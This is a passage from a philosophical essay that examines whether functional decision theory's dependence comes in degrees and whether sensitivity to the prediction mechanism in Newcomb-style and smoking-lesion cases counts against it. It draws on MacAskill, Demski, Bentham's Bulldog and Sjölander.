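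Kment argues that followers of CDT go wrong by comparing options while holding fixed facts that may be incompatible with those options. In his view, an agent evaluating an option should hold fixed the facts that her decision doesn't affect, but she should also assume that the option is compatible with them. Suppose the option is raising her arm. If the facts determine what she does, assuming that they are compatible with raising her arm means assuming that they made her raise it, which is how a follower of EDT reasons. If the facts leave her act open, the assumption adds nothing, and she should reason like a follower of CDT. When she isn't sure which is true, she should average the two evaluations, weighted by how likely she thinks it is that the unaffected facts determine what she does.

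Suppose the weights are the agent's credences, *h* is her credence that her act is predetermined, and the predictor is also 99% accurate if it is. The advantage of one-boxing is then *h* × $979,000 − (1 − *h*) × $1,000, which is positive when *h* exceeds 1/980. The advice of Kment's theory also switches, but the switch depends on the agent's beliefs about determinism, not on whether a lesion or a predictor filled the box. Kment notes that his account agrees with standard CDT about some Newcomb cases and disagrees about others. It also requires him to restrict the principle that one should always choose a dominant option.

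The same calculation applies to the lesion version of the box problem if the agent has no tickle. Someone who gave determinism even a 1% chance would take one box in that problem and give up smoking in the smoking lesion. This conclusion will put off anyone who thinks she should obviously smoke, because few people can claim to be 99.9% sure that the past doesn't determine what they do.

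## Whether dependence on a decision comes in degrees

FDT's change of choice in MacAskill's series is harmless if *d*, the degree of dependence, rises gradually, but involves a jump in value if *d* rises all at once. MacAskill doubts that *d* has a definite value, because it seems to depend on which algorithm a physical process is running, and he denies that there is a fact about that.

### The foreign calculator

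In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land. The foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so for 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. The minus sign may mean the same there as here, in which case the foreign machine adds the numbers and then negates the result. Or it may mark positive numbers there, in which case both machines run the same algorithm and only display the answer differently. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves could settle this, because which algorithm each one runs depends on how someone interprets the display.

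He applies this to Newcomb's problem. Even a predictor who simulates the agent in detail runs the agent's algorithm only under some interpretations of the simulation's symbols. FDT would then recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another, and the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. He argues that requiring only a *similar* algorithm doesn't help, because the same problem arises for similarity.

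The reversed sign by itself is only a small problem for FDT. A follower of FDT wants to know whether the box would have held something different if they had chosen differently, and relabelling the symbols doesn't affect that. Suppose a simulator prints "2" when the simulated agent takes one box, and a robot arm fills the real box when it reads "2". If the agent's reasoning had ended differently, the printout and the contents of the box would have been different too, whatever "2" means. A reader of a later essay on FDT proposed a similar test, in which two calculators run the same algorithm, for FDT's purposes, if knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other displays.

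MacAskill's other, more serious worry is about what counts as running an algorithm. On most accounts, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped to the algorithm's states. There are so many possible mappings that many processes would run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to run an agent's decision function, she would have to suppose that taking both boxes would change the economy too.

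One stricter account of computation, from the philosopher David Chalmers, requires the parts of a system to correspond to the parts of the computation and to be disposed to change as it specifies, even in situations that never arise. An economy would meet that standard only if it contained something like a working model of the agent's brain. But the standard makes dependence look all or nothing, because a lump of tissue that reproduces all but one step of her deliberation doesn't implement the same computation.

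### Demski's answers

Demski agreed that a satisfactory account shouldn't imply that every algorithm is running everywhere. But he thought he needed facts about computation for other reasons. If having a mind means carrying out the right computations, whether an animal is suffering depends on which computations are happening in it. He also wanted such facts for reasoning about which of several possible observers one might be.

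MacAskill could respond by giving up the computational view of the mind, which is already controversial. Even if he keeps it, that view requires knowing only which computation a brain is running. FDT also requires knowing what else would have been different if that computation had produced a different output, and a theory of consciousness doesn't provide that information.

Demski's other suggestion does more to make dependence a matter of degree. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so they don't expect the world to contain the correct probability of rain tomorrow. Logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if a computation had a different result, might likewise belong to the agent's model of her situation. Then *d* is her own estimate and can take any value from 0 to 1, so no particular cell in the tissue has to mark a border.

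Two sensible people with the same evidence might disagree about *d*. If the first puts it at 0.0005 for a particular clerk and the second at 0.002, then under FDT the first should take both boxes and the second should take only one. Demski accepts that this extra indeterminacy is a disadvantage, even for people who are already used to some.

He also grants that nobody knows what logical counterfactuals look like. He thinks this problem is serious enough to seem damning unless every other theory shares it, which he suspects is the case. For example, an agent who follows EDT might prove from her own source code that she will take both boxes, which would leave her no sensible way to condition on taking only one. Demski originally argued that CDT has the same problem because physics is mathematics. He dropped that argument when a reader pointed out that asking what would follow from changing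 a physical system's state doesn't require supposing any false mathematics.

*Logical induction* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This partly answers the complaint, which MacAskill cites, that a probability function must be certain of every logical truth. But Demski says it has so far produced only a kind of conditional probability closer in spirit to EDT. He also mentions toy agents that work out their options from what they can prove about themselves. These agents have a well-defined set of possibilities to compare, even though each will take only one action. But a proof either exists or it doesn't, so this approach suits all-or-nothing dependence.

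To make the switch gradual, a follower of FDT needs a connection that can be weak or strong but isn't merely evidence, which neither tool yet provides.

### A Scottish fairy tale

Demski also questioned whether *d* has to be zero for MacAskill's nationality predictor. Suppose 10% of Scots read a particular fairy tale as children, and this is connected with why one of them, the agent, takes both boxes. If her reasoning had led her to take one box, the other readers might well have done so too, and the statistics about Scots would have been slightly different. Demski added that a change of 10% may not be enough to change the prediction.

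Whether it is enough depends on what the other Scots do. Suppose that the predictor fills every Scot's box if more than half of Scots take one box, and that everyone who read the tale decides the same way.

| One-boxers who never read the tale, as a share of all Scots | If the tale's readers take one box | If they take both boxes | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 64% one-box: full | 54% one-box: full | 0 |
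| 45% | 55% one-box: full | 45% one-box: empty | 1 |
| 36% | 46% one-box: empty | 36% one-box: empty | 0 |

An agent who knows the figure in the left-hand column knows whether her output matters, but usually she won't know the figure. If she thinks every figure from 0 to 90% is equally likely, there is a one in nine chance that it lies between 40% and 50%, where the tale's readers make the difference. So *d* is about 0.11, and one-boxing is about $110,000 better. If the predictor instead fills each box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, *d* is 0.1 and one-boxing is $99,000 better.

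In these calculations, each Scot either decides as the agent does or doesn't. The intermediate values of *d* come from the size of the crowd and the agent's ignorance. So *d* can vary gradually even if sharing an algorithm is all or nothing.

But much depends on how the tale affects its readers. If it teaches them an argument that they still use, their choices vary with that argument's conclusion. If it only makes them greedy, it works like a lesion, and the agent could have reached a different conclusion without any change in theirs. Demski suggests a "logico-causal" reason for the regularity, which fits the first possibility better. A real childhood influence would probably have both effects to some extent.

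### Correlation, or what else?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is easier to apply to a crowd of people who reason exactly as the agent does than to one person who reasons similarly. In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog asked how an agent's algorithm would have to vary with her brother's, or with that of a twin who is very similar but not identical to her. He argued that defenders of FDT have no good answer.

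Defenders of functional decision theory might measure the connection by correlation. The agent would imagine learning that her algorithm takes one box, and ask how confident she would then be that the box was full. This measure comes in degrees and is easy to apply to a brother or a rough simulation. But if the predictor relies on a gene that goes with two-boxing, learning that her algorithm one-boxes would also make her confident that she lacks the gene. She would then take one box, and for the same reason she would refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion. Bentham's Bulldog calls the resulting theory "updateless EDT". It applies EDT to the choice of an algorithm, evaluated as if the agent had not yet learned the particulars of her situation.

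One repair would count only correlations with the outputs of *other algorithms*, which excludes the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog's lesion-checking algorithm is a counterexample to this rule, because once an algorithm links the lesion to the illness, the rule tells the agent not to smoke. Defenders who count correlations between algorithms also lose their reply to MacAskill's intermediary, which was that the intermediary makes no difference as long as nothing new depends on the decision.

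If defenders give up on correlation, they need some other measure of how similar two algorithms are. That measure can't depend on how often two people's decisions match, or on irrelevant resemblances such as whether they make the same jokes. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that any single measure would stand out as the right one.

He adds a puzzle about identical algorithms. An agent is in a prisoner's dilemma with someone whose psychology was exactly like hers at every moment before the choice, and the other player defects. If she defects too, they seem to have run the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated, because then the other player would have cooperated as well. If she cooperates, they ran different algorithms, so the other player's defection didn't depend on her choice and she should have defected.

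If she doesn't know his choice and thinks there is a 90% chance that they share a decision function, *d* is 0.9, and at the stakes in Lewis's version she should cooperate. But Bentham's Bulldog asks what she has most reason to do given all the facts, including the fact that he defects. Under an all-or-nothing account, she should still have rejected whichever option she takes.

Some people sympathetic to FDT are happy to use correlations. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) presents the theory as advice to do what you would have committed to in advance. It concedes in a footnote that this doesn't settle which counterfactuals to use with an agent who is similar but not identical, and suggests that evidential ones may work. That would make dependence a matter of degree. But without a "tickle" (a noticeable urge to smoke that accounts for the correlation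 between smoking and disease), committing to give up smoking would be as good a sign of health as giving it up, so a person who reasoned this way would commit to abstaining.

A reader who replied to Bentham's Bulldog argued from proof rather than statistics. Suppose that an agent in a red room plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room, and that their programs are written in languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. She assumes that her program cooperates. Exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout the record of its computation gives a valid record of the twin's, and the change of language provably doesn't affect behaviour. So if she cooperates, he does too. This proof requires no data on how often the two agree, but it works only because one program is an exact translation of the other, so there is no such proof about a brother.

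A defender might combine the two approaches by considering an observer who knows every physical fact about the agent and the predictor before the forecast, but hasn't yet worked out how anyone's reasoning will end. In the lesion version of the box problem, she knows who has S and therefore which boxes will be full, so she learns nothing more about the box from the agent's output. With a faithful simulator, she doesn't yet know what will be in the box, and she learns almost everything about it from the agent's output. With the algorithm that checks for the lesion, she can already infer the result from the lesion, so she again learns nothing from the output.

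On this proposal, *d* measures how much such an observer would learn from the output. With this measure, FDT would recommend smoking, which it would not do with a simple correlation. The value of *d* could rise gradually as the lump of tissue reproduced more of the agent's deliberation. It would also depend on how much the observer had already calculated, since someone who had finished every calculation would find no dependence anywhere. The proposal therefore needs a theory of what to believe about unfinished calculations. Logical induction is an attempt at one, but nobody has shown that it would give the right values of *d*. Bentham's Bulldog could fairly point out that *d* still measures a kind of correlation, though using it doesn't turn FDT into EDT.

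### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, the variant proposed in a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, avoids impossible worlds altogether. Its author doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. Instead, an agent looks for a workable mapping between her own decision process and something else in the world. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is her baseline.
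2. She searches for "likely-true" mappings between her decision process and parts of the world.
3. For each mapping, she finds the way of deciding that would be best if the other process followed suit. She weights this by the probability *p* that the mapping holds, and assumes with probability 1 − *p* that the world behaves as it does in the baseline.
4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the baseline. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

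A mapping here is a way of relabelling inputs and outputs. If *f* is her decision process and *g* is the other one, a mapping φ connects them when

*g* = φ ∘ *f* ∘ φ⁻¹

Translating *g*'s input into *f*'s terms, applying *f*, and translating the result back always gives *g*'s output. For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and adds or removes the minus sign on the output. It doesn't matter what the foreign manufacturer meant by the sign.

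The mapping needn't cover everything. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it is enough to know that both players will make the same choice. But the mapping must be useful, so the agent can ignore any accidental resemblance between her brain and the US economy unless she finds one she could profit from. According to the proposal, nobody has found one. This handles MacAskill's example in practice, though it doesn't show that a useful mapping of this kind couldn't exist.

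An agent can find mappings by ordinary methods, such as comparing source code, noticing that two different sorting programs always return the same list, or searching for inputs on which two processes disagree. She can also use randomised trials to find out whether a predictor follows people's decisions or relies on something like a gene.

Such a trial could estimate *d*. Suppose researchers teach a random half of the participants an argument for one-boxing before the predictor examines anyone. In that half, 80% take one box and the predictor fills 70% of the boxes. In the other half, both figures are 30%. The lesson raised one-boxing by 50 percentage points and the share of full boxes by 40, so the forecast seems to have changed for about four in five of the people whose choice changed. This suggests that *d* is about 0.8 for them, as long as the lesson affects the forecasts only by changing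 how people decide. If the predictor were reading a gene, the lesson would not change the share of full boxes.

This partly answers the complaint that there is no prospect of measuring degrees of dependence. A causal decision theorist would accept the trial's result but deny its relevance, because the lesson comes before the forecast and can causally influence it, whereas a choice made afterwards can't.

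### How the verdict changes along the series

The author of pragmatic FDT thinks MacAskill understated the number of switches. The advice can change several times and in different directions:

| Predictor | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Take both boxes | Deciding differently doesn't change where someone was born |
| A perceptive person with good instincts | Usually take both boxes | The connection is real but limited |
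| A faithful simulator | Take one box | The simulation decides as the agent does |
| A simulator, when the agent can tell whether she is simulated | Take one box if simulated, both if real | The simulation's choice fills the box, and the real agent takes everything |

The last row doesn't really continue MacAskill's series. This agent can reliably fool the simulator, so the simulator isn't a reliable predictor of her and the case is no longer Newcomb's problem. Ordinary FDT gives the same advice, because her decision function receives different inputs inside and outside the simulation.

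The perceptive person is a better test. Suppose that she forecasts the agent's choice correctly if the mapping holds, and that otherwise the box's contents are unrelated to the agent's decision. The weighting in step 3 then gives the earlier formula for the advantage of one-boxing, with *p* in place of *d*. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the perceptive person can follow the agent's reasoning, one-boxing is $49,000 better. Yet under the proposal, the agent should usually take both boxes, and the perceptive person will foresee this, so the agent gets only $1,000. At the usual stakes, taking both boxes is justified only if the chance that the person can follow the agent's reasoning is below one in a thousand. The proposal's advice is more plausible with $500,000 in the transparent box, because the agent should then take both unless *p* is above one half.

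The requirement in step 2 that a mapping be "likely-true" could explain the mismatch, if the agent rules out a 5% mapping before weighting it. But this brings back a cutoff. Suppose "likely" means more likely than not. When *p* is 49.9%, she ignores the mapping and values one-boxing at $1,000 less than two-boxing, but at 50.1% she values one-boxing at $500,000 more. This jump is less defensible than the one in all-or-nothing FDT, since the agent herself thinks the two cases are almost equally likely to involve dependence.

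The weighting already makes a sufficiently improbable mapping irrelevant, so the requirement isn't needed to exclude silly ones. It may be meant only as advice about where to look, since nobody can examine every possible mapping. That would be reasonable, but an agent should then search harder when there is more to gain, and should never discard a mapping she has found merely because it is improbable.

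Step 4 has a similar defect. Suppose one of 20 forecasters filled the box, and for each there is a 0.06% chance that this forecaster filled it and that the forecast followed the agent's reasoning. Taken one at a time, each mapping makes one-boxing $400 worse, so none beats the baseline and the agent takes both boxes. Together they give a 1.2% chance that the box's contents depend on her decision, which makes one-boxing $11,000 better. Adding the chances before comparing the options would fix this.

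With those two repairs, the value of one-boxing rises smoothly with *p*. The connection itself still either holds or doesn't, and the degrees come from the agent's uncertainty about whether it holds.

### A blurred or hidden line

Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* also seems to treat dependence as all or nothing. It defines subjunctive dependence in terms of several implementations of the same function, which have identical results for logical reasons. Read strictly, this definition doesn't allow for something that half implements a function. A defender who accepts the strict reading can still hope that the line between implementing a function and not implementing it is vague or unknown.

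If the line is vague, like the line between a heap of sand and a few grains, then at some stages the lump of tissue neither clearly runs the agent's algorithm nor clearly fails to, and no single cell makes the difference. The agent could weight the verdicts by the proportion of reasonable ways of drawing the line that count the tissue as running her algorithm. If 30% of them did, *d* would be 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294, and one-boxing would be $293,000 better. But nobody has said which ways of drawing the line are reasonable or how to count them, so this weighting replaces a sharp jump with the indeterminacy that MacAskill also complains about. But he can't make both complaints about the same cell, since a sharp jump there requires a fact that he says doesn't exist.

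If the line is sharp but hidden, the agent can spread her credence over its possible positions, as with the clerks. The less she knows about where the line is, the more this smooths the values. Suppose there are 1,000 cells and her credence about the line's position forms a bell curve centred on the 500th. The standard deviation measures how widely the curve is spread.

| Standard deviation | First cell at which she takes one box | Largest change in value from one cell to the next |
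|---|---|---|
| 100 cells | 192nd | about $3,900 |
| 10 cells | 470th | about $39,000 |
| 1 cell | 497th | about $335,000 |
| She knows it is the 500th | 500th | $980,000 |

With the widest curve, the values hardly change at the point where her choice switches. Two-boxing is about $19 better at the 191st cell, and one-boxing is about $14 better at the 192nd. As she learns more about the border, the largest change from one cell to the next grows until the full jump returns.

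The table also shows that uncertainty moves the switch towards the lesion end. At these payoffs, a credence of about 0.1% that she has already passed the border is enough to make one-boxing better. With the widest curve, she therefore starts one-boxing more than 300 cells before where she thinks the border most likely is. If the transparent box held $500,000, she would start at the 503rd cell.

The same low threshold could lead her to abstain in the smoking lesion too. There, FDT recommends smoking only if she is at least 99.9% sure that the lesion doesn't depend on her decision. The lesion contains no trace of her reasoning, but she also has to be that sure of the account of dependence that makes this relevant. If she gives 1% credence to the view that correlation is the right measure, and averages over the rival accounts, abstaining is worth $8,800 more than smoking. She could refuse to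 average over rival accounts, but she would then need a reason to keep averaging over where the line falls.

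## When sensitivity to the mechanism counts against a theory

Even if the options' values change smoothly along MacAskill's series, FDT gives opposite advice at the two ends, although 99% of the boxes match the choices at both. MacAskill calls this arbitrary. But every decision theory responds to some facts and ignores others, so his objection needs a principle about which facts a theory may respond to. His essay suggests more than one such principle, some much better than others.

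### Tiny changes

The principle MacAskill comes closest to stating is that no tiny physical change in S can alter what a person ought to do. Ordinary thresholds, such as the last few fibres of a fraying rope, show that this is false in general. A large change is a series of tiny ones, so if no tiny change matters, no large change does either. The principle would therefore imply that the advice should be the same for a lesion and a predictor, but also that a climber who trusts a whole rope should trust its last fibre.

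A narrower principle would be that a tiny change should not greatly alter how much better one option is than another. The complaint about jumps in value rests on this principle, and it counts only against versions of FDT that treat dependence as all or nothing.

### Same statistics, or same causal powers

A critic might say that the size of the steps doesn't matter, and that cases with the same correlations between acts and outcomes deserve the same advice. FDT violates this rule, but so does CDT. An attendant who fills the box after watching the agent choose, as in the coin example, can match the predictor's statistics, yet a follower of CDT takes one box with the attendant and both with the predictor. EDT satisfies the rule, provided that the correlations are the ones that remain given everything the agent knows.

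The rule that the same correlations deserve the same advice is nearly EDT. Everyone agrees that the agent should take one box when the attendant is watching, so under this rule she should also take one box when a lesion has filled it. She should also give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because she would certainly give it up if smoking caused cancer at those rates. So nobody who thinks she should smoke can use this rule against FDT. That seems to include MacAskill, since the view he recommends at the end of his essay is a form of CDT.

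Causal decision theorists would instead prefer a rule that gives the same advice in cases where a choice has the same causal powers. Whether a lesion or a predictor filled the box, the agent's choice can't affect its contents, so under this rule the advice should be the same.

This rule has a similar defect. Suppose a fair coin toss decided whether the box was filled. Followers of all three theories would take both boxes, and the choice has the same causal powers there as in Newcomb's problem. The rule therefore implies that everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which followers of EDT and FDT deny. It doesn't even guarantee constant advice along the series, because Neal's causal decision theorist changes her answer once she suspects that she is the simulation and that her choice has new effects.

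Yudkowsky and Soares make the same criticism of arguments from dominance. Which act dominates depends on what one holds fixed while comparing them, so each theory has its own notion of dominance, and dominance can't serve as a neutral test between theories. On EDT's notion, for example, refusing to smoke "dominates" in the smoking lesion.

### A difference that explains the advice

A more modest demand is that if a theory gives different advice in two cases, some difference between them should explain why. This doesn't assume any of the three theories. CDT meets the demand because the choice influences the attendant but not the predictor. EDT meets it when a felt desire changes its advice about smoking, because the choice is then no longer evidence. A theory that recommended one-boxing only on Tuesdays would not meet it. MacAskill makes this demand when he asks why it should matter so much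 that S influences the box through another agent.

FDT's explanation is that the forecast depends on how the agent decides and the lesion doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this asymmetry "makes all the difference" to a follower of FDT. It is at least the right kind of explanation. It doesn't depend on whether the intermediary is an agent, so it is consistent with the defenders' reply on that point, and if *d* rises gradually along the series, it explains a gradual change in value.

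Critics doubt that the relation exists. Bentham's Bulldog points out that every FDT recommendation depends on it, and he thinks there is no fact about how other algorithms would differ if the agent's did, except perhaps when two algorithms always give the same output. If he is right, the relation can hardly explain FDT's advice, and FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

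That seems too strong. People gave good causal explanations long before anyone had a theory of causation, and they can often tell whether a forecaster is following their reasoning. But they could test their causal claims by changing one thing and seeing whether another changed. Nobody can change the output of a fixed function, so a follower of FDT has to rely on indirect tests, such as the randomised trial of a lesson in one-boxing.

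Other critics would accept the relation and deny that it matters. They would argue that the money is either in the box or not, and that knowing what the box would have held if the agent's reasoning had ended differently doesn't help her get more out of the box in front of her. A follower of FDT answers that she is choosing how the reasoning ends. Neither side can then explain its position further. A causal decision theorist has much the same difficulty explaining why influence matters and evidence doesn't.

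MacAskill can accept that lesions and predictors differ and still advise taking both boxes, because on his view the difference affects what sort of person one should become but not what one should do afterwards. He proposes judging everything by its expected utility, including acts, characters and rules, and favours a causal version that he calls global CDT. Under global CDT, taking both boxes is the right act once the predictor has gone, but before the forecast it is better to be the sort of person who takes one. The lesion gives no similar reason to become someone who abstains, since a settled habit of abstaining wouldn't remove it.

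### Who ends up rich

Yudkowsky and Soares think results can settle the matter, because agents who respond to the mechanism as FDT recommends get more utility. One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich, and David Lewis used the taunt as the title of a 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* The argument is that one-boxing has a foreseeably better return. In a blog post also titled *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz says this is the only argument for one-boxing that Arif Ahmed discusses at any length in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

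The argument is awkward for FDT because one-boxers get rich at both ends of MacAskill's series. The table is based on the 99% figures and on half of people taking one box. In the middle row, a simulator and a process that reads S are equally likely to have filled the box. As before, the figures for the decision function cover cases in which deliberation determines the choice.

| What filled the box | Average winnings of people who take one box, against both | Average winnings if the decision function outputs one-boxing, against two-boxing | What the second box adds to a person's winnings |
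|---|---|---|---|
| A process that reads S | $990,000 against $11,000 | $500,000 against $501,000 | $1,000 |
| Either, with equal chances | $990,000 against $11,000 | $745,000 against $256,000 | $1,000 |
| A faithful simulator | $990,000 against $11,000 | $990,000 against $11,000 | $1,000 |

People who take one box are $979,000 richer on average in every row. If that alone justified one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, it would also justify it in the lesion version. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares cite their agents' wealth only when there is a predictor. In the smoking lesion, they say CDT outperforms EDT, although abstainers live longer on average than smokers. To be consistent, they must compare what different outputs of the decision function would earn, and that comparison already uses subjunctive dependence.

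Bentham's Bulldog objects that followers of EDT tend to end up better off than other people in the smoking lesion problem, because they are less likely to smoke and so are healthier on average. If theories are judged by whose followers end up with the most utility, EDT beats FDT in this problem.

Whether he is right about the averages depends on how the lesion works. In the box version, suppose first that S either affects people's tastes or bypasses their deliberation. Followers of EDT then have S as often as anyone else, so they average $500,000 while followers of FDT average $501,000. But suppose instead that S works by making people favour EDT, so that 99% of EDT's followers have it and only 1% of FDT's followers do. EDT's followers then average $990,000 and FDT's average $11,000. The objection works only if the lesion is of this second kind, which is unusual but coherent.

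A follower of FDT can answer that these people are lucky to have their lesions, and that their luck doesn't show they decided well. Someone without S who adopted EDT would not acquire S and would only forgo $1,000.

This is a good answer, but a causal decision theorist can say the same about having been predicted to one-box. When two-boxers choose, their opaque boxes are usually already empty. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers the taunt by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue, in which a two-boxer objects to comparing people who had different opportunities. The two-boxer eventually gives up the familiar versions of CDT for a new causal theory, on which the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the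 wealth they end up with. On a simple version of that standard, two-boxing wins in every row of the table, since the second box always adds $1,000.

Another dialogue, *Newcomb University*, features a follower of CDT who keeps receiving electric shocks. In a note, *Newcomb University* suggests a possible defence that every outcome available to this person involves a shock, so choosing an ordinary shock over a worse one is no embarrassment. The note adds that opponents might define "available" differently. A follower of FDT considers the million available to anyone whose decision function could output one-boxing, while a follower of CDT considers it available only to someone whose box is already full.

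### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They admit that a problem can reward a bad theory. For example, a predictor could pay only people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and nobody would take that as evidence for "alphabetical decision theory". But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision.

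Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and claim that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate. This excludes an example from Bentham's Bulldog, in which a predictor gives a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, because the reward is for behaviour in a different problem. They concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, if someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does, the agent always loses. The problem seems unfair to the agent, even though the punishment depends only on what people do in it.

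A deeper difficulty is that a causal decision theorist will deny that the million depends on behaviour in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has already gone. The problem is fair only if subjunctive dependence counts. On that reading, MacAskill's series starts with an unfair case, since S determines who gets the million, and the cases become fairer as *d* rises. Restricting the contest to fair problems therefore favours theories that track *d*. MacAskill says that doing best in a class of problems nobody can define is a weak argument for FDT, and he thinks that claiming victory in the standard cases begs the question.

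### What "the most utility" means

MacAskill also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use "gets the most utility" in several senses. Sometimes they mean that people who follow FDT get more of what they want, apparently over a lifetime. Elsewhere they mean the average result if someone faces the same dilemma repeatedly, or the expected result, without saying when to calculate it or whose probabilities to use. They also write about performance in practice, performance in fair problems, and choices that do well in possible worlds other than the agent's own.

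He takes the lifetime sense to be the main one, and thinks it changes the subject. In chess, a player wins by checkmating her opponent's king, but she plays better if she follows rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out too early. He says CDT and EDT are meant to specify what makes an act right, as checkmate determines who has won. The theory that is best to follow is more like the rules of thumb. Which theory that is depends on what the world is like, and it wouldn't be CDT, EDT or FDT, because no human brain could carry out their calculations at every moment.

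MacAskill's example replies to a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They ask whether parents who believe in another theory should hide the textbooks from their children. MacAskill answers that he would hope his child followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, and CDT if he knew she lacked it.

His answer depends on whether a parent is hoping for good news, which is an evidential measure of success, or for teaching that has a good effect, which is a causal one. Hearing that his daughter follows EDT might be good news about her genes, but teaching her EDT wouldn't improve them. A parent who is choosing what to teach, and knows that the gene is already settled, should prefer a theory that lets her enjoy smoking.

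Abram Demski suggested a more precise meaning, that the best theory has the highest expected utility under the probabilities an agent starts with in a given problem. MacAskill objected that someone who initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since learned that she prefers hummus would then have to choose avocado. Demski replied that this standard ranks policies, which assign an action to each thing one might learn. Taking whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer has higher expected utility under the starting probabilities than always taking avocado.

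The standard also gives an odd result in MacAskill's case Bomb, where an agent must take one of two open boxes. The box on the right costs $100. The box on the left contains a visible bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put it there because a simulation of the agent chose the box on the right. FDT recommends taking the left box. People with that policy almost never find a bomb, so by the probabilities before the prediction, the policy is better unless avoiding that death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Bentham's Bulldog replies that among people actually facing the bomb, those who follow CDT or EDT do better.

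Whatever one thinks of Bomb, Demski's standard doesn't settle the dispute about lesions and predictors. To rank policies, an agent still needs the probability that the box is full, supposing that her policy is to take one box, and the theories disagree about that probability. Updateless EDT, as Bentham's Bulldog calls it, also uses the starting probabilities, and it advises against smoking. Demski acknowledges that the standard becomes unclear in the examples that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise, where the agent is uncertain about logical facts.

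### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander proposes a measure that can be calculated without accepting FDT. He imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one decision theory, perhaps through education. The theory's score is the average utility that would result, written E(U(*d*)), where *d* is the imposed theory, not the degree of dependence.

He proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if followers of each theory have correct estimates of the quantities it uses, and if following a theory affects people's utility only through their acts. In his diagram of the smoking lesion, the imposed theory doesn't affect the lesion, so teaching people EDT doesn't make them healthier. In the box version, half the population has S whichever theory they are taught, so people average $500,000 under EDT and $501,000 under CDT. He admits a "touch of circularity" in assuming that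 EDT's followers have correct estimates, since they need correct statistics about choices they haven't yet made.

On the same assumptions, the best theory is what Sjölander calls personal decision theory, which tells each agent to maximise what the act would bring her individually rather than what it would bring people on average. Suppose that smoking is better for 70% of people and worse for 30%. Followers of CDT, as Sjölander defines it, would all smoke, and 70% of them would do well. Followers of personal decision theory would all do well if they knew whether smoking was better or worse for them.

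In Newcomb's problem the second assumption fails, because the theory that people follow can affect the forecast. The predictor might, for example, notice eye movements, body language or neural activity that the theory influences. Let Δ be the probability that she forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus that probability if everyone follows EDT. If *x* is the sure sum and *z* the large prize, Sjölander shows that CDT scores better than EDT when

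Δ < *x* / *z*

At the usual stakes the threshold is 0.001, the same as FDT's threshold for the degree of dependence. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and the imposed theory changes none of these, Δ is zero and followers of CDT get $1,000 more than followers of EDT. If the predictor instead forecasts two-boxing for 80% of people under CDT and 30% under EDT, followers of CDT average $201,000 and followers of EDT average $700,000. Personal decision theory also recommends two-boxing and does no better than CDT.

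Sjölander doesn't score FDT, but he assumes that theories recommending the same choice produce the same forecasts, so FDT's score follows from its advice. Where Δ and the degree of dependence are equal, FDT matches the better of the other two theories in every case along MacAskill's series. If EDT always recommends one-boxing, it loses $1,000 a person at the lesion end, and if CDT always recommends two-boxing, it loses $979,000 a person at the predictor end. By this measure, sensitivity to the mechanism is a merit.

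A theory that sometimes chooses at random could score slightly higher. Sjölander finds that if the best chance of two-boxing lies between 0 and 1, it is the point at which a small increase in that chance raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by *x*/*z* times that increase. If that probability were the square of the chance of two-boxing, the best chance would be 0.05%, and the gain over always taking one box would be 25 cents.

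However, the effect of imposing a theory on everyone can differ from the effect of one person following it. In Neal's impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills every box if most people take one box. Teaching everyone to one-box fills all the boxes, so Δ is 1 and the measure strongly favours one-boxing. But a single two-boxer in that population would leave with $1,001,000. FDT recommends one-boxing to her only if enough of the others share, or might share, her decision function.

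A causal decision theorist can also accept all of Sjölander's results and still favor taking both boxes. CDT itself recommends teaching people to one-box before the forecast, just as it recommends the binding promise. Yudkowsky and Soares find it damning that CDT would have its followers stop using it for future problems of this kind. They prefer to call a way of deciding rational only if the best theory endorses its use. Bentham's Bulldog replies that they need an argument against distinguishing beneficial dispositions from rational acts. If a predictor blackmails only people who would give in, it is better to be someone who wouldn't, but someone already being blackmailed for $100 may still be wise to pay.
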